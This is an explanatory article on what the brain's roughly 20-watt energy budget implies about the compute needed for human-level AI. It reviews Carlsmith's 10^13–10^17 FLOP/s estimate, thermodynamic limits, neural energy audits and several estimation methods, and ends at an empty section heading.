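# The human brain's energy efficiency as evidence about the compute needed for general intelligence

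## The argument from the brain to cheap intelligence

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Common estimates hold that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does. Physics limits an ordinary computer running on 20 watts to close to 10^22 elementary steps per second. Some researchers conclude from these figures that human-level intelligence needs only a tiny fraction of the computation that the same energy could power. Others reply that the brain is already about as efficient as a practical machine can be, or that the figures do not measure the same thing.

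### The units

A joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so a brain running on 20 watts uses 20 joules each second and just under half a kilowatt-hour a day. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 span four orders of magnitude, and the highest is ten thousand times the lowest.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s counts such operations per second, and FLOP/J counts them per joule. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, connects them in one line to work out how much machine thinking a given power supply could support:

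operations per second = watts × operations per joule

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, for instance, a machine that matched it on 20 watts would need an efficiency of 5×10^13 FLOP/J.

FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer does arithmetic. The computer also needs enough memory to hold the data and enough bandwidth to move it to the processor. Eugene Izhikevich, who builds computer simulations of brains, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses (the connections between neurons) in one simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith (2020) mentions this case in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, but wherever he gives a figure in FLOP/s, he assumes the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to use all of them.

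The physical ceiling is measured in bit erasures, operations that destroy one bit of information so that the earlier state can't be recovered. Each erasure must release a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer bound. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer report, Carlsmith (2020) calculates that this limits a 20-watt system to about 7×10^21 bit erasures per second. One FLOP on a present-day chip erases many bits, so dividing this limit by 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the estimates for the brain, would overstate the headroom. Carlsmith's adjustment for this lowers the ceiling to between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP/s, still at least a hundred times the highest brain estimate.

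### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts.
2. At most about 10^17 operations per second suffice to match it, given the right software.
3. Physics allows far more operations than that for the same energy.
4. Machines can do the same work at a cost that is not vastly greater than the brain's.
5. People can find or train such machines at a feasible cost.

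Conclusion: human-level cognition needs only a tiny fraction of the computation that is physically available.

Carlsmith uses a modest definition of "match". A machine matches the brain if it can turn the same kinds of inputs into outputs of the same quality. For example, it could read the description of a hard software problem and produce working code within an hour, or read a paper submitted to *Nature* and write a competent review within a week. The argument does not depend on whether the machine would be conscious.

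If the conclusion is read only as a claim about what physics allows, it needs only premises 1 to 3. Premise 2 is the least certain of these. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. So 10^17 is the top of a range that looks plausible, and there is a real chance that the true requirement is higher.

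Most people who use the argument want the stronger conclusion that engineers could build minds that run on little compute, which requires premises 4 and 5. Someone could grant that the brain uses little energy and has modest computational needs, but deny that silicon can imitate it with similar resources. The brain computes with molecules and ions in salt water, and its methods may be inefficient to reproduce in digital arithmetic. Someone could also grant that such a mind is possible in silicon, but deny that anyone will find it. A finished system may need little compute to run even if finding or training it costs more than anyone can pay.

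### What one example can establish

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) that the brain is the only existence proof we have that general intelligence is possible. The brain also shows that 20 watts and about a litre and a half of tissue are enough to produce it. We can draw this inference without understanding how the brain works, which is a large part of its appeal.

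The brain's 20 watts is only an upper bound on the minimum power that general intelligence requires. Showing that the minimum is close to 20 watts would require an argument about every possible design, which a single example cannot provide. The brain is made of cells, so it also doesn't show that a machine made of transistors could be equally efficient. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, concludes that the brain's energy use is "merely a proof of existence", and that other systems might do the same mental work far more or far less efficiently. In one of Sandberg's examples, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, with billions of neurons active throughout, while a computer does it almost instantly. The computer is faster because it handles the list in a compact form, while the person has to go through it item by item at the speed of deliberate thought.

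Carlsmith makes the same point about operations with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks, and you know of only one such bridge. If it is made of brick, you can count the bricks. If there are 100,000, you know that 100,000 are enough, but you don't know the minimum, because a better design might need only half as many. If the bridge is made of steel, you can still work out a number of bricks that would do the same job, but it is unclear what it would mean to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is *equal* to.

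People often confuse sufficient, minimum and "equivalent" compute. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s describes sufficient compute, an amount that would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software. Minimum compute is the least that any software would need to do this, and it may be far lower. "Equivalent" compute, the figure that journalists tend to ask for, has no settled meaning. In a typical example, IFLScience quotes Advait Madhavan of the US standards agency NIST as saying that the brain performs the equivalent of an exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second. This is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, but the two figures contradict each other only if they are estimates of the same quantity.

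Carlsmith considered four families of meaning for "equivalent" and found a problem with each. It might mean the computation needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, which is close to the minimum and hard to infer from an example. It might mean the computation needed to do them in a brain-like way, but the number then depends on how brain-like the method must be. It might refer to systems that realistic training could discover, which raises the question of what training can discover. Or it might rest on a looser analogy between brains and human-built computers, and Carlsmith suspects that such analogies either reduce to the earlier meanings or raise new problems. Sharma counts in "brain-equivalents" of 10^16 FLOP/s each, but offers them as a rough yardstick and disclaims any suggestion that this much hardware would amount to a mind.

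An error in the sufficiency estimate weakens the argument only if the estimate is too low. If 10^15 FLOP/s is more than enough, the minimum is lower than that and the conclusion is stronger. However, Carlsmith reports a conversation in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of its resources. On those tasks, the sufficient amount of compute would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

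### Where the comparison came from

Estimates of the brain's processing rate go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. In work published posthumously in 1958, von Neumann assumed 10^10 nerve cells, each taking in about 14 bits per second, for a total of roughly 10^11 bits per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec did the most to turn such numbers into forecasts. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls being frustrated in the early 1970s by a mainframe that was hopelessly slow at even basic stereo vision, and inferring that the rest of the nervous system would be even harder to match. A count of switching events in the brain gave about 10^12 operations per second, while the computers then available to AI researchers managed 10^6. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing machines were already fast enough and that the field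 was short of ideas, to the extent of "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do something similar. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. In the 1980s, Moravec had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead and got 10^13. The tenfold difference is a fair indication of how much the estimate depends on the method. Based on the higher figure, the 1998 paper predicted that cheap machines with enough power would appear in the 2020s.

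The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the comparison famous. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2023. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he used a figure twice as high and acknowledged that the software was the more controversial part. The obvious objection to such forecasts is that a fast enough computer still needs software in order to think. Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts plotted hardware, but both men saw this problem and made further arguments about software.

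Published estimates of the brain's computation are less independent than they seem. In Carlsmith's review, the most common method was to multiply the number of synapses by the average rate at which neurons fire and assign some amount of computation to each signal. The results ranged from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, mainly because the estimates used different synapse counts and firing rates. If the method is wrong, all of these estimates are wrong.

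Carlsmith's report, which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, came out of an effort by the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to judge when advanced AI might arrive. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when hardware would equal the brain, but Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, in principle, for any cognitive task that a brain can do. He set aside the difficulty of creating the software. A colleague, Ajeya Cotra, was to use his answer as one input to a separate estimate of what it would cost to train such a system.

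### What depends on the answer

The dispute matters because it affects how far AI could advance beyond human level, and how fast. Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) describes two possibilities. If the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits on energy efficiency, hardware could still become a million times more efficient after machines match people. Cannell estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, or much less if AI speeds up the work. If the brain is already near the limits, most of the possible improvement will have happened by the time machines match it, and further progress will be slow. Cannell thinks the brain is near the limits, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks it is far from them.

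Hardware alone may not improve enough in the two decades. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. If energy efficiency grew at the same pace, improving it by six orders of magnitude would take about 34 years. But they also estimate that better hardware, better algorithms and rising investment together multiply "effective" compute about tenfold a year.

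The comparison with the brain also applies to software. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation as people to learn the same amount, and they expect the upper limit on efficiency to be well above the brain's. That limit matters most if AI systems start improving AI systems. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth must eventually level off. But if it levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, even a short runaway phase could produce an enormous increase in ability.

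The brain's 20 watts can also be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, against 10 watts for the brain, and that closing this trillionfold gap would take about 120 years. Sandberg divided the 10 terawatts by the average energy computers then used per operation, and found that Krauss must have assumed the brain performs about 4×10^20 operations per second, more than nearly anyone else assumes. Sandberg remarks that anyone free to choose that number can get whatever energy requirement they like. Most of the disagreement over premise 4 is likewise about how many operations the brain performs, though it appears to be about watts.

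Room for more computation also does not guarantee equal room for more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities grow in proportion to effective compute or whether each further gain of the same size takes many times more compute than the last. If each gain takes ten times as much, five orders of magnitude of headroom allow five such gains.

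## What the brain's 20 watts pay for

The 20 watts in premise 1 is the rate at which the brain burns fuel. Much of that fuel keeps cells alive, carries signals over distance or turns into heat before it does any work. The power needed for thinking therefore depends on which of these uses and losses we include, and defensible estimates range from a tenth of a watt to about a kilowatt.

### Measuring the fuel

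The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, which it burns with oxygen. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for a young adult's whole brain. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so this comes to 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. A cruder method gives a similar answer. *Power of a Human Brain*, a collection of such estimates, converts a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day into a steady 116 watts and assigns 20% of that to the brain, or 23 watts. This estimate is probably a little high, because the 20% is a share of the energy the body uses at rest, while the diet also fuels movement.

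*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to measure where the brain takes up glucose, which is positron emission tomography (PET). The subject receives a slightly altered, radioactive form of glucose. Brain cells take it up and begin to break it down like ordinary glucose, but the breakdown stalls at an early step and the tracer stays trapped in the tissue. Its radiation shows where it has collected. The scan can't show whether a cell went on to burn its ordinary glucose completely. This matters because complete burning yields about 30 molecules of ATP (adenosine triphosphate, which carries energy within cells) from each glucose molecule, while the first stage alone yields two.

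*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) gives the most detailed breakdown of the brain's energy budget. Recent PET studies put the brain's glucose supply at 17.0 watts, below the traditional 20. About 11% of that is glucose that the brain takes up but doesn't oxidise, and another 8.89 watts is lost as heat. Only 6.19 watts reaches the cells' machinery as ATP. Of this, 3.09 watts goes to the cortex's grey matter, which holds its cell bodies and most of its synapses. White matter, the long insulated fibres that connect distant regions, gets 1.85 watts, and the cerebellum and everything else share the remaining 1.25. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues, 2026) uses Levy and Calvert's totals to calibrate a simulated network.

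### The cost of a spike

A resting neuron has a voltage across its membrane, with more sodium outside and more potassium inside. When the neuron fires, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in. This reverses the voltage and triggers the next stretch of membrane, so a spike travels along the axon, the fibre that carries signals away from the cell. The sodium flows in without using the cell's energy because it moves from higher to lower concentration. The cell uses energy afterwards to restore the balance, as pumps in the membrane push the sodium back out using one ATP molecule for every three ions.

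When the spike reaches a synapse, calcium enters the axon's tip, which releases a packet of a signalling chemical, usually glutamate. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving neuron, more sodium flows in, and that neuron's pumps have to remove it. Support cells called astrocytes use more ATP to collect and recycle the glutamate.

Lennie estimated how much energy a spike uses in a human neuron by scaling up an earlier analysis of rat neurons. Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses (about 17,500 per neuron), and Lennie assumed that each spike is transmitted at only half of them. By this estimate, one spike uses 2.4×10^9 ATP molecules. Currents in the receiving neurons account for 52% of this and conduction along the axon for 33%. Most of the rest goes to releasing and recycling glutamate and to the spike's spread through the neuron's own dendrites, the branches that receive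 its inputs.

Tonielli and colleagues take an ATP molecule to supply about 10^-19 joules, so a spike uses about 2.4×10^-10 joules. Dividing the synaptic part of that energy among the 8,750 synapses that respond gives roughly 1.5×10^-14 joules for each spike through a synapse. The physicist Karlheinz Meier, whose estimate appears in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, used 10^-10 joules for a spike and 10^-14 for a synaptic transmission. He assigned 10 watts to spikes and 10 to synapses, which leaves none of the brain's 20 watts for upkeep.

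Upkeep takes much of the brain's energy, and Lennie used this to work out how often neurons can fire. The human cortex uses 3.4×10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Ion pumps use half of that, mostly to maintain resting voltages, which leaves 3.9×10^20 a minute for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause. Spread over 19 billion neurons, this allows an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or one every six seconds. A neuron that responds strongly fires about 50 times a second, so only about 1 in 312 could do so at once. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

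Many other energy budgets use an average of 4 spikes per second, 25 times Lennie's figure of 0.16. Lower estimates of the energy used per spike explain little of the gap. *Energy Demand and Metabolite Partitioning in Spatially Lumped and Distributed Models* (2014) notes that later research reduced the estimated energy needed to conduct a spike to about a third of the early figure. Applying that correction to Lennie's numbers raises the rate the brain's energy supply can support to only about 0.22. Even when Lennie set all the main uncertain quantities to favour low energy use per spike, the result was 0.94. The main difference is that Lennie derived the firing rate from the energy supply, whereas the budgets that Tonielli and colleagues draw on assume 4 spikes per second and calculate the energy use from that.

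Estimates of how much of the brain's energy goes to signalling vary widely. Lennie attributes 13% of the cortex's energy use to spikes and their effects. Jamadar and colleagues cite an energy budget in which signalling takes 70% of the energy in grey matter, and Tonielli and colleagues use 60%. In brains so deeply anaesthetised that electrical activity stopped, ATP use was still at least 40% of its level under mild anaesthesia. That limits signalling to about 60% of the mild-anaesthesia total, but it doesn't exclude a share as low as Lennie's. This uncertainty affects every estimate of the brain's computation that uses a firing rate.

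Even 4 spikes per second is slow for a neuron. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), neurons would transmit the most information at about 250 spikes per second, but the most information *per ATP molecule* at fewer than 10. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told the magazine that evolution had favoured information per molecule. On this view, the brain's low firing rate saves energy, and its neurons could signal much faster if energy were unlimited.

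### Computation and communication

Levy and Calvert divided the cortex's energy use between communication and computation. They define communication as moving information without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. They treat each neuron as estimating something about the world from the signals it receives and expressing the result in the time between spikes. On this view, the energy for computation is the ATP needed to restore the ion balance after the excitatory currents that lead to each spike. The energy for communication goes to firing the spikes, recycling the packets that hold glutamate, and maintaining the resting voltage of the axons.

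By these definitions, computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts and communication uses about 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. A further 27% of the cortex's energy, or about 1.3 watts, goes to growing and rebuilding synapses. In *Brain power* (2021), a commentary on the audit, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian infers that more than a quarter of the energy a brain uses goes to continued learning.

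Balasubramanian also calls computation the "more subtle concept" of the two, and the 0.1-watt figure depends heavily on how one defines it. Levy and Calvert count the resting voltage of axons as communication, but the budget that Jamadar and colleagues cite classes 82% of white matter's energy as non-signalling, and most of that maintains resting voltages. In the same budget, synaptic transmission takes 49% of grey matter's energy. If all of that counted as computation, the figure would be 1.5 watts instead of 0.1. One could also argue that a network of neurons computes only by exchanging signals, so communication is part of the computation in a task like recognising a face.

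Levy and Calvert's other main result is that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the minimum possible energy. How inefficient this makes the neuron look also depends on how computation is defined. In an earlier paper, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) found a gap of more than 10^8 between a neuron and the thermodynamic limit when they described the neuron simply by the signal transformation it performs. They then separated communication within the neuron from its computation and found that communication accounted for 99.998% of the energy use. Removing that share alone would shrink a gap of 10^8 to about 2,000, and they predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation runs close to the physical limit.

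### The price of a thought

Hard thinking barely changes the brain's total energy use. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed imaging studies and concluded that goal-directed tasks raise the brain's glucose use by only about 5% above rest. At 20 watts, that is about one extra watt, or less than one kilocalorie over an hour of concentration. Making the task harder adds little more. In one experiment they describe, the largest change came when people switched from rest to an easy version of the task.

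Local changes can be much larger. Lennie cites a rise of about 50% in the visual cortex when people go from darkness or closed eyes to a rich, flickering image. The whole-brain figure stays small partly because other regions use relatively less during a task, especially those most active when the mind wanders. Even the 5% may overstate the extra work, because tasks and sensory stimulation raise glucose use by more than oxygen use (Theriault et al., 2023). This suggests that cells burn some of the extra glucose only partially and get far less ATP from it.

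A thought needs more than one watt, which is only the extra power a brain uses to concentrate when it is already running. The resting brain regulates the body, consolidates memories and, some neuroscientists think, constantly predicts what will happen next. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this background activity also lets the brain respond quickly, and that with less of it the brain would be slow to start a task. A machine that had only the extra watt would lack the background activity that lets the brain concentrate with so little additional power.

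The energy a task uses also falls with practice, at least in mice. In *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) used a fluorescent sensor to track glucose inside the neurons of mice as they learned. In a maze with a water reward, the mice cut their time from more than a minute to under 20 seconds within three trials. Glucose in the hippocampus, a region essential for spatial learning, dropped most sharply on the first run and much less on later ones. In a second experiment, the researchers blocked the shortest route after 15 trials. Glucose consumption jumped again, although overall neural activity, which they measured with a calcium sensor, did not change significantly.

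Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in the motor cortex when mice learned to reach for a pellet. Over seven sessions, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%, and each successful reach used less glucose. A drug that blocks protein synthesis, given after early sessions, delayed the learning and prevented the drop in glucose use. This suggests that the circuits have to be physically rebuilt before they use less energy.

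The sensors record relative changes in small patches of tissue, so the study doesn't measure energy use in joules, and many of its recordings come from seven or fewer animals. It does show that the same task can use different amounts of energy, even in the same brain. An expert and a beginner may use different amounts of energy locally to solve the same problem, while each brain draws close to 20 watts in total. The maze result also weakens the link between spikes and energy use, because relearning used more fuel without a clear rise in overall activity. An estimate based on firing rates alone could miss some of the energy used in learning.

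### Which boundary to use

The table shows how much the boundary changes the efficiency a machine would need to match the brain on the same power, assuming for illustration that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

| Boundary | Power | Efficiency needed | Comparable part of a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in the cortex | 0.1 W | 10^16 FLOP/J | Arithmetic circuits alone |
| Whole brain | 20 W | 5×10^13 FLOP/J | Complete computer, with memory and interconnect |
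| Whole body | 100 W | 10^13 FLOP/J | Computer plus cooling and power delivery, or a robot |
| Body and food system | about 1,000 W | 10^12 FLOP/J | All of that plus the fuel behind the electricity |

The top and bottom rows differ by four orders of magnitude, the same spread as the range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. A fair comparison therefore uses the same system boundary for the brain and the machine.

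The 0.1 watts the brain uses for computation is comparable only to the power used by a chip's arithmetic circuits. Comparing it with a chip's total power would greatly overstate the brain's relative efficiency, because chips also use most of their energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, which is about 64,000 times as much.

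The whole brain's 20 watts is the right figure to use when arguing from the brain that intelligence can run on little power. No brain has ever thought on 0.1 watts with its communication and upkeep switched off, so the brain doesn't prove that intelligence is possible at that power. The rest of the body is easier to leave out, because the heart, lungs and gut deliver fuel and remove heat, which a power supply and a fan can do for a machine.

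The whole body's power use is the better figure for comparing a worker with a data centre, whose electricity use includes cooling, or with a robot that has to move. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell rates AI agents that draw a kilowatt each as 100 times less efficient than the brain but only 10 times less efficient than the whole human body. (With the brain at 20 watts, the first ratio would be 50.) A comparison by hours worked should also count the energy a person uses during the rest of the day. If someone works eight hours a day, a body that runs at 100 watts uses 300 watt-hours for each hour worked.

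The food system's energy use is relevant only when estimating how much energy a society uses to get mental work done. If farming, processing, transport and cooking take ten joules for every joule that people eat, a ratio often quoted for the United States, then feeding a 100-watt body takes about a kilowatt. The brain's share would be 200 watts. A comparable figure for a computer would include the energy in the fuel burned to generate its electricity, which for a coal or gas plant is typically two to three times the electricity delivered.

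## How many operations per second would match the brain

Researchers can't count the brain's operations the way they can measure its energy use, because nobody knows which events in a brain count as computing. Carlsmith therefore estimated indirectly how much compute would be enough to match the brain. He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the compute needed to model the brain's cells and produces the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He used three other methods as checks. The functional method scales up from parts of the brain that software can partly imitate, the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and the limit method uses the Landauer bound to set a ceiling.

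### Counting spikes through synapses

The mechanistic method assumes that a process inside a cell affects behaviour only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that responds to incoming signals as the cell does can therefore take its place, even if it leaves out most of the cell's chemistry. Replacing every relevant cell in this way would give a model that can do what the brain does, at a cost with three parts:

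total FLOP/s = standard signalling between neurons + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling consists largely of spikes arriving at synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total. Carlsmith assumes that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through synapses each second.

The firing rate is a weak point in Carlsmith's estimate. He relies on Lennie's energy calculation, which put the average at 0.16 spikes per second, and at most 0.94. The experts he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10, and many older estimates of the brain's computation used about 100. Recordings may overstate the rate because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex rarely fire. If the true average is 4, as many energy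 budgets assume, the top of Carlsmith's range rises fourfold. Lennie's own numbers for the cortex (19 billion neurons, 17,500 synapses each, 0.16 spikes per second) give about 5×10^13 spikes through synapses per second, which is in the lower half of Carlsmith's range.

The simplest model uses one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the computer only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are around five bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

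His high-end figure is 100 FLOPs per arrival. Of these, 40 come from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The other 60 allow for complications, such as synapses often failing to release their transmitter when a spike arrives. Multiplying 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second by 1 to 100 FLOPs gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

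### The budget for each neuron

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. Simulations usually update every neuron at every time step, often a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but these frequent updates cancel out that difference.

| Neuron model | Arithmetic | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
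|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOPs every 1 ms | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 FLOPs every 0.1 ms | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations describing how ion channels produce a spike. Izhikevich's model replaces these equations with two simpler ones and, by his account, reproduces the same kinds of firing. Carlsmith thinks running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron would be more than enough to match the brain, and he has the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

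In one review, simple models correctly predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. However, the experimenters had injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, which bypasses the dendrites. No one can yet record or control all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, so nobody knows how well these models handle realistic input. In *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, Hasler and Marr (2013) called it an open question whether the integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up inputs until they cross a threshold, was even the right first approximation.

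### Learning and other signals

A computer that matches the brain must also be able to learn. Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, so Carlsmith estimated the compute needed for several candidates. Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train AI systems, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a fixed network, because each learning step adds a second pass through the network in reverse. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several internal variables that change at different speeds, which helps new memories form without erasing old ones. This model might multiply the compute needed by 2 to 30.

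Some of the physical changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appear or vanish in two weeks. Carlsmith concluded that 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse would probably cover learning too, though he counts this among his largest uncertainties. Levy and Calvert found that 27% of the cortex's energy goes to growing and rebuilding synapses, which is consistent with a modest compute allowance for learning if energy use is a guide to computation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for a larger allowance because the brain may also be tuning its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

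Brains also signal in other ways, some of which clearly matter to behaviour, but these add little to the compute estimate if they are slow, rare or imprecise. Neuropeptides, for example, are signalling molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of neurons. Releasing one packet of them can take about 400 spikes. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so if each needed as much compute as a neuron, they would only double the total. By one estimate, each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The electric fields around active neurons shift a neighbour's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

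Gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells, are harder to dismiss. A simulation may have to update them every millisecond, a thousand times as often as a synapse that receives one spike per second. They would then account for most of the operations unless they were about a thousand times rarer than synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor, but a count of them would be better evidence.

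The budgets for synapses, neurons and learning all come out near 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but they aren't independent estimates. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse and noticed that two more orders of magnitude would cover many of the models he considered plausible. The range therefore reflects the models he found reasonable and isn't a statistical confidence interval.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

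Moravec's estimate of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina covers only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also adapts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, compensates for its own delay in tracking moving objects, and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Moravec multiplied his estimate by 100,000 to scale from the retina to the brain, based on volume, but this ratio is also uncertain. Carlsmith found that it is 1,000 to 10,000 by number of neurons, about 4,000 by energy use, and 100,000 to a million by number of synapses. Applied to Moravec's retina estimate, these ratios give 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain.

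Estimates based on neural-network models of the retina are much higher. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a model to predict how a salamander's ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve, fire in response to natural images. Batty and colleagues did the same for primates. Carlsmith estimates that these models need roughly 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, so modeling all of them would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

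The network estimates for the retina are at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Part of the gap arises because Moravec estimated the compute needed to do the retina's job, while the networks reproduce the firing of individual cells. The networks probably also use more compute than necessary. The salamander model needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to a black-and-white image 50 pixels wide. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs half as much to classify ten larger colour images per second. Carlsmith takes the retina models as weak evidence that his range is too low.

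Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, using the image classifier EfficientNet-B2. This network matches people fairly well on a standard test of image classification, and networks of its type predict some of the activity in the visual cortex. Running it on ten images a second, about as many as a person can recognise, takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much bigger the network would have to be to classify images as reliably as people do. If the share is 10% and the network must be 10 times bigger, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. If the share is 1% and the network must be 100 times bigger, it takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His highest estimate is 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

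Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the share has a true value. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The choice of task also matters, because a program that locates the objects in a picture as well as classifying it uses about 300 times as much computation per image as one that only classifies it. AI systems that can converse, write code and interpret pictures cover much more of what a brain does, so they are a better comparison than an image classifier.

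### Comparing how information moves

The communication method looks for a computer that moves about as much information as the brain and uses that computer's arithmetic speed to estimate the brain's equivalent. The assumption is that a well-designed computer balances its arithmetic against its ability to move data. Christiano estimated for Carlsmith that a spike carries about 10 bits, and that the brain moves about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 over short ones. The V100, an AI chip common in 2020, moves 3×10^11 bytes per second to and from other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory. Both rates exceed the brain's, and the chip performs 10^14 FLOP/s, which suggests that the brain's equivalent is 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

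Comparing memory gives a very different answer. If each synapse stores about a byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, which is equal to the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100 GPUs. Together, those GPUs would perform 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s.

The research group AI Impacts used a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow links in a large network, and treated each spike through a synapse as one link followed. Eight supercomputers performed a fairly steady 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they followed per second, which implies 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. This estimate depends on the same count of spikes through synapses as the mechanistic method, so it isn't an independent check on that count. Carlsmith puts little weight on either version.

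### The case for higher numbers

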